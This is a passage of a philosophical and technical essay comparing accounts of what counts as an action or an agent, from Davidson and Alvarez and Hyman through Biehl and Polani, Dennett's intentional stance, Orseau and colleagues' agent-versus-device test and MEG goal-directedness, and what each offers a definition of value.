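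On this view, two actions are the same if and only if their results are the same event. A queen kills the king by pouring poison into his ear, which she does by moving her hand. Davidson counts one action, but Alvarez and Hyman count three because the hand's movement, the pouring of the poison and the death are different events. Philosophers widely agree that little else depends on how we count. But anyone who defined value by counting violations of an agent's boundary would have to decide whether the king suffered one or three.

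On this theory, nothing is both an action and an event, but many inanimate things are agents. To act is to exercise a power to make something happen, and acid has the power to dissolve zinc. The sun acts when it bleaches a curtain, and oxygen acts when it rusts iron. Richard Taylor had objected that it is never "up to" the acid whether it dissolves the zinc. Alvarez and Hyman agree, but say this shows only that the acid can't choose whether to use its power. The man who drops the zinc into the acid can choose, and can do so for a reason, so they count him and the acid as different kinds of agent. Likewise, a roofer acts if he throws down a tile, and so does the wind if it blows the tile off the roof.

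Distinguishing actions from events therefore doesn't tell us whose interests matter. Alvarez and Hyman call acid an agent but deny that this gives it intentions or purposes. This doesn't undermine a definition of value based on preferences, because an agent that wants nothing adds nothing to a sum of satisfied preferences. But someone who defines value by agents' power to act would have to specify that only powers an agent can choose to use are valuable.

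The pupils raise the question of which agent is acting. Alvarez and Hyman doubt that a person causes the brain events that make her arm rise, and think that parts of her body do. They place the boundary between her agency and her parts' agency near the contraction of her muscles, but are unsure which side the contraction itself falls on. The narrowing of the pupils would probably count as an action of the iris, in which case one person's body contains a great many agents.

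### A norm that can go unmet

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, ask what kind of system can act at all. They set three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system is distinct from its environment, as a cell is when it builds and repairs its own membrane.
- **Asymmetry of interaction.** The system is an active source of what passes between it and the environment, and doesn't merely get pushed around.
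- **Normativity.** The system regulates this activity according to a norm, which it can fail to meet.

They combine these into a definition of agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and so helps sustain itself. Even very simple protocells, the forerunners of living cells, can meet it.

A bacterium that swims away from sugar may starve, so in a sense it went the wrong way. The standard comes from what the bacterium needs to continue existing, and it would apply even if nobody were watching. A marble in a bowl has no such standard, because it obeys the laws of motion wherever it stops. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes the difference by saying that in agents, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever a system does can't capture this difference, because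 no system could fail by that standard.

The spider qualifies, but the acid doesn't, because no outcome of the reaction would count as a failure for the acid, and the reaction uses the acid up. A glider in the Game of Life keeps its pattern as it crosses the grid, but it can't steer around a block in its path, so it seems to fail the third condition. It is less clear whether the glider meets the first condition, and some theorists argue that where a system ends depends on the observer's choice of frame.

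The conditions are better at identifying agents than at identifying their actions. The narrowing of the woman's pupils protects her eyes from too much light, so it looks like adaptive regulation, arguably more so than hailing a taxi does. Self-maintenance is also a poor guide to what people want. A hunger striker would fail by the definition's only norm, though she may be achieving exactly what she set out to do. But Barandiaran traces agency from protocells up to human autonomy, so he doesn't treat bare survival as the whole of it.

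The definition isn't limited to living organisms, since, as Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, none of its three conditions mentions being alive. Tomczyk argues that this approach, unlike one based on intentions, can count groups and combinations of people and machines as autonomous agents. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that artificial systems lack even minimal agency on this account, because it requires metabolic self-maintenance.

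### What each answer offers a definition of value

| | Raising an arm | Pupils narrowing | Spider walking | Acid dissolving zinc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | action | no action | no action, if spiders lack beliefs and desires | no action |
| Frankfurt | action | no action, since she doesn't guide it | action | no action |
| Chisholm, Steward | action | no action | probably an action for Steward | no action |
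| Alvarez and Hyman | action | probably an action of the iris | action | action |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | the woman is an agent | arguably regulation, as in acting | the spider is an agent | the acid isn't an agent |

Davidson's account is the most useful for a definition based on preferences, because it links every action to a desire that helps explain it. But it applies only to something that already has beliefs and desires. Someone who starts from a physical description still has to find them, which is the location problem niplav raised.

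Definitions based on power could use Frankfurt's notion of guidance to decide which movements are within an agent's control, or they could use Steward's two-way powers, which resemble moves in a game because the agent could have done otherwise. Both accounts take the agent as given. Frankfurt's requires knowing who is guiding the movement, and agent-causal theories end their explanations at the agent.

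Alvarez and Hyman's account requires only things with causal powers, so it can be applied almost anywhere. It is most useful where value depends on consent, because a patient consents to the surgeon's making a cut, not to a cut as such. But the account doesn't say whose consent is needed.

Of these accounts, only Barandiaran and colleagues' is meant to explain what makes something an agent without assuming an agent at the start. A definition based on boundaries could take from it both a boundary and a reason why crossing it may be bad for what lies inside. A definition based on preferences would gain much less, because the account can explain why starvation is bad for the woman but not why she would rather take a taxi than a bus.

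## If fixed laws produce every event, where are the moves?

In a game about the woman who hails a taxi, her moves might be "hail a taxi" and "wait for the bus". In a world like the Game of Life, a fixed rule produces everything that happens, including the rising of her arm. She has nothing to add, and the rule doesn't include waiting for the bus as an alternative. Adding chance to the rule wouldn't give her moves either, because if a cell lives with probability 0.3, that probability is part of the rule.

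Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, accept all of this. In their model worlds, a fixed rule sets the probabilities of each cell's next value based on present values. The Game of Life is a special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Philosophers commonly say that an individual makes its actions happen, rather than having them merely happen to it. But nothing in these worlds can make anything happen beyond what the rule produces, so Biehl and Polani explain actions differently.

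Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma in which either the laws of physics don't determine everything or agents don't exist. He points out that although the same laws hold everywhere, regions of space with people in them differ from regions without, if only because they are usually far more dangerous. He tries to identify that difference rather than find a gap in the laws.

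### What nobody in the surroundings can foresee

Biehl thinks we speak of actions where the workings are hidden from us or too complicated to follow, as they are in a brain. We don't call a sunrise an action, and people stopped taking lightning for an act of Zeus as they came to understand how it works. If we could keep track of everything in a brain, he believes, its activity would look to us like an apple falling to the ground.

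This seems to make action depend on how little the onlooker knows. Biehl and Polani therefore look for events that no observer inside the world could predict, however clever. An advantage of their definition is that they never have to define an observer.

Biehl and Polani begin with *entities*. An entity is a pattern in space and time, meaning certain cells at certain steps together with their values. A glider's forty-step journey is such a pattern, and the glider occupies different cells as it moves. Almost any scattered collection of cells and steps is also a pattern, so the theorist has to choose which patterns count as entities. Biehl and Polani call the chosen collection the *entity-set* and leave the criterion for choosing it open.

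An entity of this kind already contains the results of anything it did, so it has no freedom left. To find its actions, Biehl and Polani go through it step by step and ask whether a different entity could have been in its place.

Let x be the actual history and a an entity in it. Write A(t) for the cells that a occupies at step t, and a(t) for those cells together with their values. Then a performs the action a(t+1) if the entity-set contains an entity b that meets four conditions:

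1. b occurs in a different history y, which the rule allows: y ≠ x and p(y) > 0.
2. At t, the two entities occupy the same cells: B(t) = A(t).
3. At t, the rest of the world is the same in both histories: x(t) without a(t) equals y(t) without b(t).
4. At the next step the entities differ: a(t+1) ≠ b(t+1).

Both entities must exist at t and at t+1, and the actual history must itself have a probability above zero.

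The third condition matters most. Any observer of the entity is part of its surroundings, which are the same in both histories. The observer is therefore in the same state whether it faces a or b, and can't know which of the two next steps is coming. It may have been able to tell the histories apart earlier, but by step t it has no trace of the difference.

The conditions are symmetrical, so if a acts, b acts too, and Biehl and Polani call b's next step a *co-action*. There may be several different co-actions, and together with the action they closely resemble a player's list of moves. One answer, then, is that the moves are in other histories that the same rule allows. Nobody lives through more than one history, so Biehl considers why a second should matter. He replies that an onlooker who can't tell which entity she faces has to prepare for both next steps, as a chess player prepares for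 her opponent's possible replies.

The entities can differ at the next step in two ways. In a *value action*, they occupy the same cells, but the cells have different values. In an *extent action*, they occupy different cells, as when a creature could have moved left or right. The usual models give the agent a fixed set of variables, so they allow only value actions.

### A cell that does nothing

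Biehl's smallest example is a world of two cells that lasts three steps. Each cell starts live or dead, with equal probability, and keeps that value. There are four possible histories, each with probability 1/4.

In the history where the top cell is live and the bottom cell is dead, we can treat the top cell's being live throughout as the entity. The alternative entity is the top cell's being dead throughout, in the history where both cells are dead. This is a different history with a probability above zero. The two entities occupy the same cell at the first step, the bottom cell is dead in both histories, and at the second step one entity is live and the other is dead. All four conditions hold, so the top cell performs an action by staying live.

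Biehl does not treat this result as a problem. He calls his definition deliberately weak and notes that a value action may leave the rest of the world unaffected. That happens here, since the bottom cell stays dead whatever the top cell does. Measuring the top cell's empowerment by its effect on the bottom cell would give zero bits.

The definition does exclude something. Suppose we change the rule so that the top cell always takes on the bottom cell's present value. The surroundings now settle what the top cell will be, no alternative entity can differ from it at the next step, and it doesn't act. Biehl and Polani connect this with a measure from information theory. When the agent is a fixed set of variables with state M and its environment has state E, the agent performs actions at step t exactly when

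H(Mₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) > 0

where H is the uncertainty, in bits, about the agent's next state for someone who knows the present state of the environment. Bertschinger and colleagues had earlier used this quantity to measure *non-heteronomy*, or not being determined from outside. It is 0 bits for the cell that copies its neighbour and 1 bit for the cell that keeps its value.

So the definition distinguishes a puppet from a stone, but it groups the stone with the woman. It also has trouble with the sleeping woman whose friend lifts her arm. The friend determines where the arm goes, so the lifting should not count as the woman's action. But the fourth condition compares the two entities' entire next states. If she might have been dreaming of something else in the same surroundings, her next state might have been different, so she counts as acting while her friend lifts her arm. We can use the definition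 to identify whether an entity is acting, but not which part of what happens in it is the action.

### A cell that flips a coin

The top cell could instead take a random value at each step, as if set by a fair coin toss. Two histories can then be identical at one step and differ in the top cell at the next. The four conditions hold again, provided the entity-set includes the top cell's career, and the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for the cell that never changes.

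Biehl and Polani anticipated this. No one can predict an event that is independent of everything else, and they admit that their reasoning suggests "all random events are actions and fundamentally so". They find this counterintuitive, and rely on the choice of entity-set, or on a later requirement that agents pursue goals, to keep random events from counting as agents' actions.

Biehl tries the first remedy in his thesis. His criterion for an entity, *complete local integration*, is that every part of a pattern makes the other parts more probable. However we split the pattern, the probability of the whole must exceed the product of the probabilities of the pieces. For the cell that keeps its value, the pattern "live now and live next" has probability 1/2, and its two pieces also have probability 1/2 each, so their product is 1/4. The whole is twice as probable as the product, which makes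 1 bit of integration. For the coin cell, the whole and the product are both 1/4, so there is no integration and no entity, and because only entities act, the coin cell doesn't act.

This works for pure noise, but Biehl then made the cells only slightly noisy, so that the pair keeps its values with probability 0.97 and changes to each of the three other combinations with probability 0.01. He found two entities that are identical at one step, in identical surroundings, but then occupy different cells, one the bottom and the other the top. Only the noise can account for the difference, but the result still counts as an action under the definition because both patterns are integrated enough to be entities.

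Biehl considers four responses:

- The definition could require that an entity's present state help to determine its next one. But then it is unclear why one should start from entities at all, since actions might be defined without them.
- The criterion for entities could be stricter, although it seems quite strict already.
- The action might be less random than it looks once we consider the entire history, because the criterion looks at all the steps together.
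- The event could stay on the books as a "proto-action" of something that has no goals and therefore isn't an agent.

He says that all of them have problems. The first seems the most natural if the aim is to find moves, because we credit people with what they do on the assumption that it had something to do with them. But it would not change the status of the unchanging cell, since only that cell's present value determines its next one.

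The criterion is also hard to apply. A seven-by-seven patch of the Game of Life over three steps has 147 cell values, which can be combined in 2¹⁴⁷ ways, or about 1.8 × 10⁴⁴. Biehl therefore worked with worlds of two cells, and it is not known whether his entities would look like gliders in a larger world.

The second remedy, goals, might deal with both the unchanging cell and the noise. But a coin toss can serve a purpose. Biehl and Polani mention random number generators as a possible counterexample, and game theorists often advise players to randomise, for instance to keep a goalkeeper from guessing the corner in a penalty kick. Neither the paper nor the thesis defines goal-directedness, so this remedy depends on finding a workable test for goals.

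### How much of the cause is inside

Another approach looks at causes and doesn't require unpredictability. Even if a fixed rule determines what a creature does, we can ask how much of the cause was in the creature and how much came in through its senses. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) asked this about simulated creatures with brains small enough to analyse completely.

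Each creature sits at the bottom of a grid of 35 by 16 units and moves left or right while a block falls diagonally towards it. It has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Its brain has at most eight nodes, each on or off, with two sensors that detect a block directly overhead, two motors, and four hidden nodes in between. The wiring is deterministic. For each of three tasks, Juel and colleagues evolved 50 populations of 100 creatures for 30,000 generations, selecting for the share of blocks that a creature handled correctly.

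To find the causes of a movement, they compare the state of the motors with the state of the other nodes one step before. An earlier state can be a cause of a later one only if the later state raises the probability that the earlier one occurred. The *causal strength* is roughly the number of bits by which the whole connection raises that probability beyond what its separated parts would. When one creature stepped to the right, one of its motors was off because its second sensor and one hidden node had both been on, with a causal strength of 1.415 bits. When the creature made the same movement 17 steps later, its first sensor was among the causes, which it hadn't been before.

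Juel and colleagues then looked for the causes of those causes, and so on, until only sensors were left or they had gone back 15 steps.

| | Baseline | One sensor | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes to catch | 1 | 1 | 1 and 4 |
| Sizes to avoid | 3 | 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Sensors | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Final fitness of at least 80% | 49 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Hidden nodes' share of the direct causes | – | higher than baseline | about the same |
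| Length of the causal chain | – | longer than baseline | longer than baseline |

The creatures with one sensor had to use memory to make up for the missing one, and their hidden nodes had a larger share in causing what they did. In the hard task, the same few movements had to suit more kinds of block, and the direct causes of what the creatures did included more nodes, both sensors and hidden nodes. In both harder conditions, the chain of causes continued for longer inside the creature than in the baseline. The density of connections to the motors hardly differed between conditions, so a wiring diagram of the motors' inputs wouldn't have shown these differences. The comparisons use only the successful creatures.

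The method handles the coin cell better than Biehl and Polani's four conditions do. The cell's being live now doesn't make any earlier state of the cell or its surroundings more probable, so its random value has no cause inside or outside the cell. But the unchanging cell scores very high, because its being live now makes it certain that it was live a step ago, and all the causes of its state lie within it. By this standard, a creature that ignored its surroundings entirely would be the most self-caused. Juel and colleagues suggest considering the inner share of the causes alongside the number of nodes involved and the complexity of the chain, rather than as a complete test of agency. The unchanging cell would score low on those two measures.

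Another problem is how far back to trace an action's causes. Evolution produced the creature's wiring, so a long enough chain of causes again leads outside the creature. Juel and colleagues leave open whether the causes of an action's causes are themselves causes of the action. They also acknowledge that they specified in advance which nodes made up the creature, and nothing counts as "caused from within" until someone has specified them.

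### An inner law that changes the targets

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, want something in the system to start the action, not just causes that lie inside the system. They propose a version of agent causation in which a second law, operating at a higher level than the physical details, fills the agent's role.

Higher levels have a well-known problem. The temperature of a room is a higher-level quantity, because it can't change unless something about the molecules changes. Philosophers say that it *supervenes* on them. Let x be the lower-level state and X = b(x) the higher-level one. Suppose the next state of the system depends on both:

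xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, Xₜ)

We can replace the higher-level state Xₜ with b(xₜ), and then xₜ₊₁ depends on xₜ alone. A mind that was merely such a higher level would therefore do nothing that its neurons don't already do. Ohmura and colleagues accept this argument and prove it as a lemma.

They respond by adding something that the lower level doesn't fix, namely a list c of equations that the higher-level quantities ought to satisfy. Suppose X and Y are two neural networks, each of which supervenes on its own connection weights. The equation XY = YX requires that applying one network after the other give the same result in either order. For a given input, the difference between the two results is an error, and a feedback process adjusts the weights to reduce it. Leaving out some further variables, there are two laws:

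xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, error of c at t)

cₜ₊₁ = P(cₜ)

The first law moves the system towards satisfying its current equations. The second, P, changes the equations and runs independently of x. The system comes to rest once it satisfies its equations. If P then replaces them, there is an error again and the system starts to move. Ohmura and colleagues identify P with the role of the "I" that initiates an act. Without P, the equations would never change and the substitution argument would apply.

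From this position, Ohmura and colleagues object to accounts that define agents from an observer's point of view. Many of these accounts build on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. Ohmura and colleagues argue that such accounts can't explain how an act begins, because predicting behavior is different from finding the mechanism that produces it. They add that the observer's judgment may depend on how much agency the observer assumed at the start. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining oneself in the way their model describes. An observer who expects only the first may overlook signs of the others.

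The first part of the objection seems fair, and it applies to Biehl and Polani too, whose four conditions don't cover mechanisms. But it isn't clear that the "I" in the dual-law model has anything that a glider in the Game of Life lacks. Ohmura and colleagues insist that their system can be built and breaks no physical law. If so, the list of equations must be stored somewhere, in a memory chip or in a pattern of neurons. We can then take x and c together as the state of the system, and p and P together as one fixed rule for it. That rule produces each change of equation along with everything else. The model describes a particular kind of inner organisation, but it doesn't resolve the original difficulty.

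The required organisation may also be too easy to achieve. A heating controller could keep the bedroom as warm as the living room by day and as warm as the hall by night. The average temperatures supervene on the air molecules, each target is an equation between two of those averages, and a clock unaffected by the air switches between the two equations. The controller appears to meet the formal conditions, yet few people would call it self-determining. Ohmura and colleagues could answer that an installer chose its targets. But they concede that it isn't yet fully clear how a system comes to set itself meaningful goals, and they take the division between the system and its environment as given.

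### Acts as functions and acts as propositions

Decision theorists have mostly asked what an act must be for someone to choose it rationally, without studying mechanisms. The two classic theories give very different answers. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), starts with a set of states of the world, which the agent doesn't control, and a set of consequences, which she cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten.

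| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| **Break it into the bowl** | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| **Break it into a saucer** | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| **Throw it away** | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

If P(s) is the probability of state s and u the utility of a consequence, the value of an act f is

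U(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s))

and the cook should choose the act with the highest value. Savage doesn't assume the probabilities and utilities. He derives them from her preferences among acts, and for this he needs her to have preferences among a great many. With two states and six consequences there are 36 functions, of which the cook can carry out three. One of the others yields a six-egg omelette and no washing-up even if the egg is rotten. On Savage's definition this is an act like any other, so being an act has nothing to do with being something that somebody can do. The theory has to get the three real options from elsewhere.

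The table's states must also leave the cook out. Savage wants a state to describe every relevant aspect of the world. If a fixed rule produces everything, a full description of the kitchen beforehand would include the cook's brain and so determine what she does with the egg. Each column lists the outcomes of three acts, but its state would then rule out two of those acts. The table makes sense only if someone has already separated the cook from the kitchen. The later theory of Cartesian frames, which also combines an agent's options with the environment's possibilities, makes that separation an explicit choice.

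Richard Jeffrey did away with the separation in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory everything that has a probability or a value is a proposition, including the acts. "I throw the egg away" is true in some courses of events and false in others, just like "the egg is rotten". The value of a proposition A is an average over the ways in which it might come true:

V(A) = Σ P(s | A) V(A and s)

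The probabilities are now conditional on the act. Suppose the cook has a good sense of smell and, without quite knowing how, tends to throw away eggs that are rotten. Her throwing an egg away is then evidence that it is rotten, and Jeffrey's formula takes that evidence into account. Critics reply that throwing an egg away doesn't make it rotten, and that a chooser should care about what her act would cause, not what it indicates. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi raised a different objection, that someone still making up her mind shouldn't assign probabilities to what she will decide.

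Jeffrey's theory is easier to apply if we start from a physical description, because a proposition can simply be a set of histories and we don't have to find a special category of acts among them. But acts then no longer stand out from other propositions. Jeffrey describes them as the propositions that the agent has the power to make true, and he assumes we know which those are. "I raise my arm" and "my pupils narrow" are both propositions about the woman in the street. Each has a probability and a value for her, and the same formula applies to both.

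## Can agents be recognised by how well goals explain their behaviour?

Biehl and Polani needed a test for goals, because without one their definition of action also covers a cell that never changes. Dennett's intentional stance suggests such a test. He holds that a system really does have beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well enough by taking the stance.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the procedure. We decide to treat the system as rational, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. When a woman stands at the kerb in the rain with a suitcase and an empty taxi approaches, we expect her to raise her arm, although we know nothing about her muscles. Dennett contrasts this with the *physical stance*, in which we predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics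 and what it is made of, and the *design stance*, in which we assume that it will work as designed. Using the design stance, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it.

The intentional stance works on some unlikely things. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. Dennett reserves the term "intentional system" for things whose behaviour the stance predicts "reliably and voluminously". Lightning probably fails the second condition, since its supposed desire predicts little beyond where it will strike.

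Under Dennett's rules, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, starting with survival, food and comfort, and then desires for whatever it believes is good for it. This is sensible for predicting what people will do, but awkward for anyone who defines value by preferences. Their definition would be circular if they needed an idea of what is good for a thing to find out what it desires. Formal versions of the intentional stance avoid this by trying out many goals and keeping those that predict behaviour.

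### A stone, a thermostat and a go program

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes three test cases from Dennett. One is a falling stone, which follows a parabola that Newton's laws predict directly. A desire to reach the ground doesn't explain the parabola, because many other paths would also get the stone there.

The thermostat is a borderline case because it can be described about as simply by a mechanism ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") as by a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting").

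The third case is a game-playing computer, for which Orseau and colleagues use a neural network from the go program AlphaGo. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. The network only reacts to the position on the board, so the intentional stance can suit a system that doesn't deliberate at all.

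Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison of descriptions into a probability. They describe a *device* by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a function that it optimises. Let x be the inputs a system has received and y the outputs it has given. Each candidate device d gives the outputs some probability, and the average over all the devices, weighted by their prior probabilities, is

M_d = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

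A similar average over goals gives M_g, the probability of the outputs if the system is an agent. With equal priors of 1/2 for "device" and "agent", Bayes' rule yields

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In the experiments, the system moves around a grid with four moves available at each step. An agent has one of four goals, each to reach a balloon of a particular colour. It makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. If we treat all values of ε as equally likely, a series of T moves that are each the only best move for the agent's goal has probability 1/(T + 1).

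A device reacts to a *context*, made up of the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. There are 24 contexts, so there are 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, tables that assign one of four moves to each context. Devices can also deviate from their tables. If a context comes up n times and the system makes the same move every time, those moves have probability 6 · n! / (n + 3)!.

Suppose the system makes ten moves, each the only best move towards the red balloon. The red goal has a weight of 1/4, so M_g is at least 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. How well a device can do depends on the route:

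- **One context.** In a straight, empty corridor the same context comes up ten times, and M_d = 6 · 10! / 13! = 6/1716, or about 0.0035. The probability of agency is at least about 0.87.
- **Five contexts, each met twice.** Each pair of identical moves has probability 6 · 2! / 5! = 1/10, so M_d = 0.00001. The probability of agency is now above 0.999.

The winding route is better evidence because a device needs a separate table entry for each context, while a single goal covers all of them. But the result also depends on the list having only four goals. With a million equally weighted goals, the red one would contribute only about 0.00000009 to M_g, and the winding route would look like a device's unless other goals on the list also explained it.

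### A triangle among balloons

The experimenters steered a yellow triangle around the grid and calculated how well each kind of description fitted its path. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better fit, and a difference of 2.3 means one description is ten times as probable as the other.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
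| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The slow trip to the blue balloon shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The balloon was hard to reach, so getting there at all was good evidence of a goal, and the agent description was about 100,000 times as probable as the device description.

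For the triangle that changed course, Orseau and colleagues used a different model of agents, which allows a change of goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Without it, the agent score was 92.14, and the device description was favoured by a factor of about a trillion. So whether the triangle counted as an agent depended on whether the model allowed agents to change their goals, as people often do.

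Orseau and colleagues think that saying the wall-follower wants to avoid walls is less appealing once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". Their list of goals didn't include avoiding walls, but adding it would probably not have made the goal-based explanation much better. A triangle beside a wall can avoid it by making any of three moves, so the goal gives each move a probability of only about 1/3. Similarly, a stone that wanted to reach the ground could take many paths there, so the goal tells us little about how the stone will move.

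The random triangle got a probability of 0.92 of being a device, but this doesn't mean the device description was good. A model that gave every move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either description. The calculation assumes that one of the two descriptions is right, so it favours the less bad one even when both fit poorly.

### Agents disguised as devices

Outside a small grid, the most general list of devices contains all computable ones, each with a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. This is a version of Ray Solomonoff's universal prior. But one of these devices is a program that takes any goal and works out the best moves. If we add a goal to this program, we get a device that behaves exactly like an agent with that goal.

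If this planning program is c bits long, the device description is never more than c bits longer than the agent description, however long we watch. M_d is therefore at least 2^−c times M_g, and P(agent) can't exceed 1 / (1 + 2^−c). For a ten-bit planner the limit would be about 0.999. Evidence for agency therefore can't accumulate without limit, but we can still recognise agents, because a realistic planner would be longer and the limit even closer to 1.

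Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior that penalises slow programs. Planning takes time, so disguised agents lose much of their weight. However, the agent descriptions are not penalised for planning time, and if every device can also be redescribed as an agent with a utility function that rewards whatever it does, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest lowering a goal's weight from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. For a ten-bit goal, this changes the weight from about one in a thousand to one in a million. Some correction seems reasonable, but we can't determine its size from a thermostat's behaviour, and a borderline case could be classed as an agent or a device depending on the size chosen.

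Orseau and colleagues' method can test a candidate agent but can't find one, because it assumes a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs. This is a more serious limit for someone starting from a physical description. The experimenters chose the triangle and its four moves, and they let devices react only to the cell ahead and the last move, while an agent's best move depended on its position on the whole map. In the Game of Life, someone would have to decide which cells are a glider's sensors and which of their changes are its outputs before M_g or M_d had a value.

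### Goals and beliefs together

The agents on the grid know the map, but in general an observer doesn't know what a system believes about its surroundings, and the same behaviour can fit different combinations of belief and desire. A man with an umbrella on a dry day may expect rain or may like carrying it.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute beliefs and goals together. Their *teleo-environment* is an imaginary environment that responds to the system's outputs and, at each step, either registers a success or doesn't. The system needn't be able to tell when it has succeeded. We may attribute the teleo-environment to the system if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success.

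McGregor and colleagues find that every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment, for example one in which any departure from that behaviour makes success permanently impossible. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) contains the technical treatment. This is the triviality argument again, but this time they assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs. The walker under the falling tree would have jumped aside if she had looked up, and we took this as evidence that she wanted to live. But she would also have jumped if she believed that any other reaction would make it impossible to get what she wanted, whatever that was. Knowing what she would have done in other circumstances therefore doesn't rule out the trivial attribution.

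McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense" a no-go theorem, and say it challenges approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues. The best reply is probably that the trivial attribution deserves a low prior because it has to spell out the behaviour it explains. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't determine which attributions are better or more natural, and they suspect that this depends on the limited memory and reasoning power of real agents.

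Their framework also shows how a goal can distort the beliefs that behaviour seems to reveal. Suppose a courier must get at least one copy of a message to a general. She is 90% sure the first copy arrived, in which case the general has marched north. Otherwise, he is still in the south. She should take the second copy south, because that guarantees one copy reaches him, whereas going north leaves a 10% chance of failure. An observer who inferred her beliefs from her route would conclude that she expects to find him in the south, though she thinks he is probably in the north. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always describe an optimal system of this kind as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided it also assumes at every step that it has not yet succeeded.

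### Looking inside

All of this uses only outward behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also use the system's internal states. They assume that we already know the physics and ask whether we can consistently interpret those states as beliefs, rather than whether goals predict better than physics does.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of choice under uncertainty. The world has a hidden state, the chooser receives signals that depend on it, and each action brings a reward. Biehl and Virgo's interpretation assigns a belief about the hidden state to each internal state of the system. When a signal arrives, the system must move to an internal state whose assigned belief follows from Bayes' rule, and it must always output the best action given its belief.

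Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which we can interpret as its probability that a hidden switch is in position 1. It gives one output if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it is higher. Suppose the number is 0, so the machine is certain that the switch is in position 2. In the model, its output then leaves the switch in either position with probability 1/2. Signal 1 has probability 1/5 if the switch is in position 1 and 3/5 if it is in position 2. If the machine receives signal 1, Bayes' rule gives

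(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 0.25

and the machine's mechanism does in fact move the number to 0.25. The switch doesn't have to exist. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent, not correct, so a machine can be an agent while being completely wrong about its environment.

Looking inside a machine rules out interpretations that conflict with its mechanism, but not the trivial ones. We can interpret any deterministic machine of this kind as believing, correctly, that the hidden state is a copy of its own internal state, and as being rewarded for whatever output it gives in that state. Under this interpretation, its beliefs update as they should and its outputs are optimal.

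Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with an interpretation. One machine with two consistent interpretations therefore counts as two agents, possibly with opposite goals. This is not a problem for a theory of interpretation, but a definition of value that adds up the satisfaction of all agents' preferences would need a rule for choosing between the interpretations. Biehl and Virgo also take the system and its inputs and outputs as given.

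### How goal-directed is a mouse?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure the degree to which a system pursues a goal. In their example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. They compare the mouse's behaviour with that of imaginary mice that want the cheese and differ only in competence. A mouse of competence β chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. For n options, goal-directedness is

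MEG = max E[log π_β(D) − log(1/n)]

where D is the mouse's actual choice, π_β(D) is the probability that a mouse of competence β would make it, and the maximum is over β. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness": each imaginary mouse is as random as its level of success permits, so the model assumes nothing else about it.

The best fit is the imaginary mouse that also succeeds 80% of the time. It predicts the real mouse with an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign for such mice. A definition of value would need it, because we can't tell from the score alone whether to give the mouse cheese or take it away.

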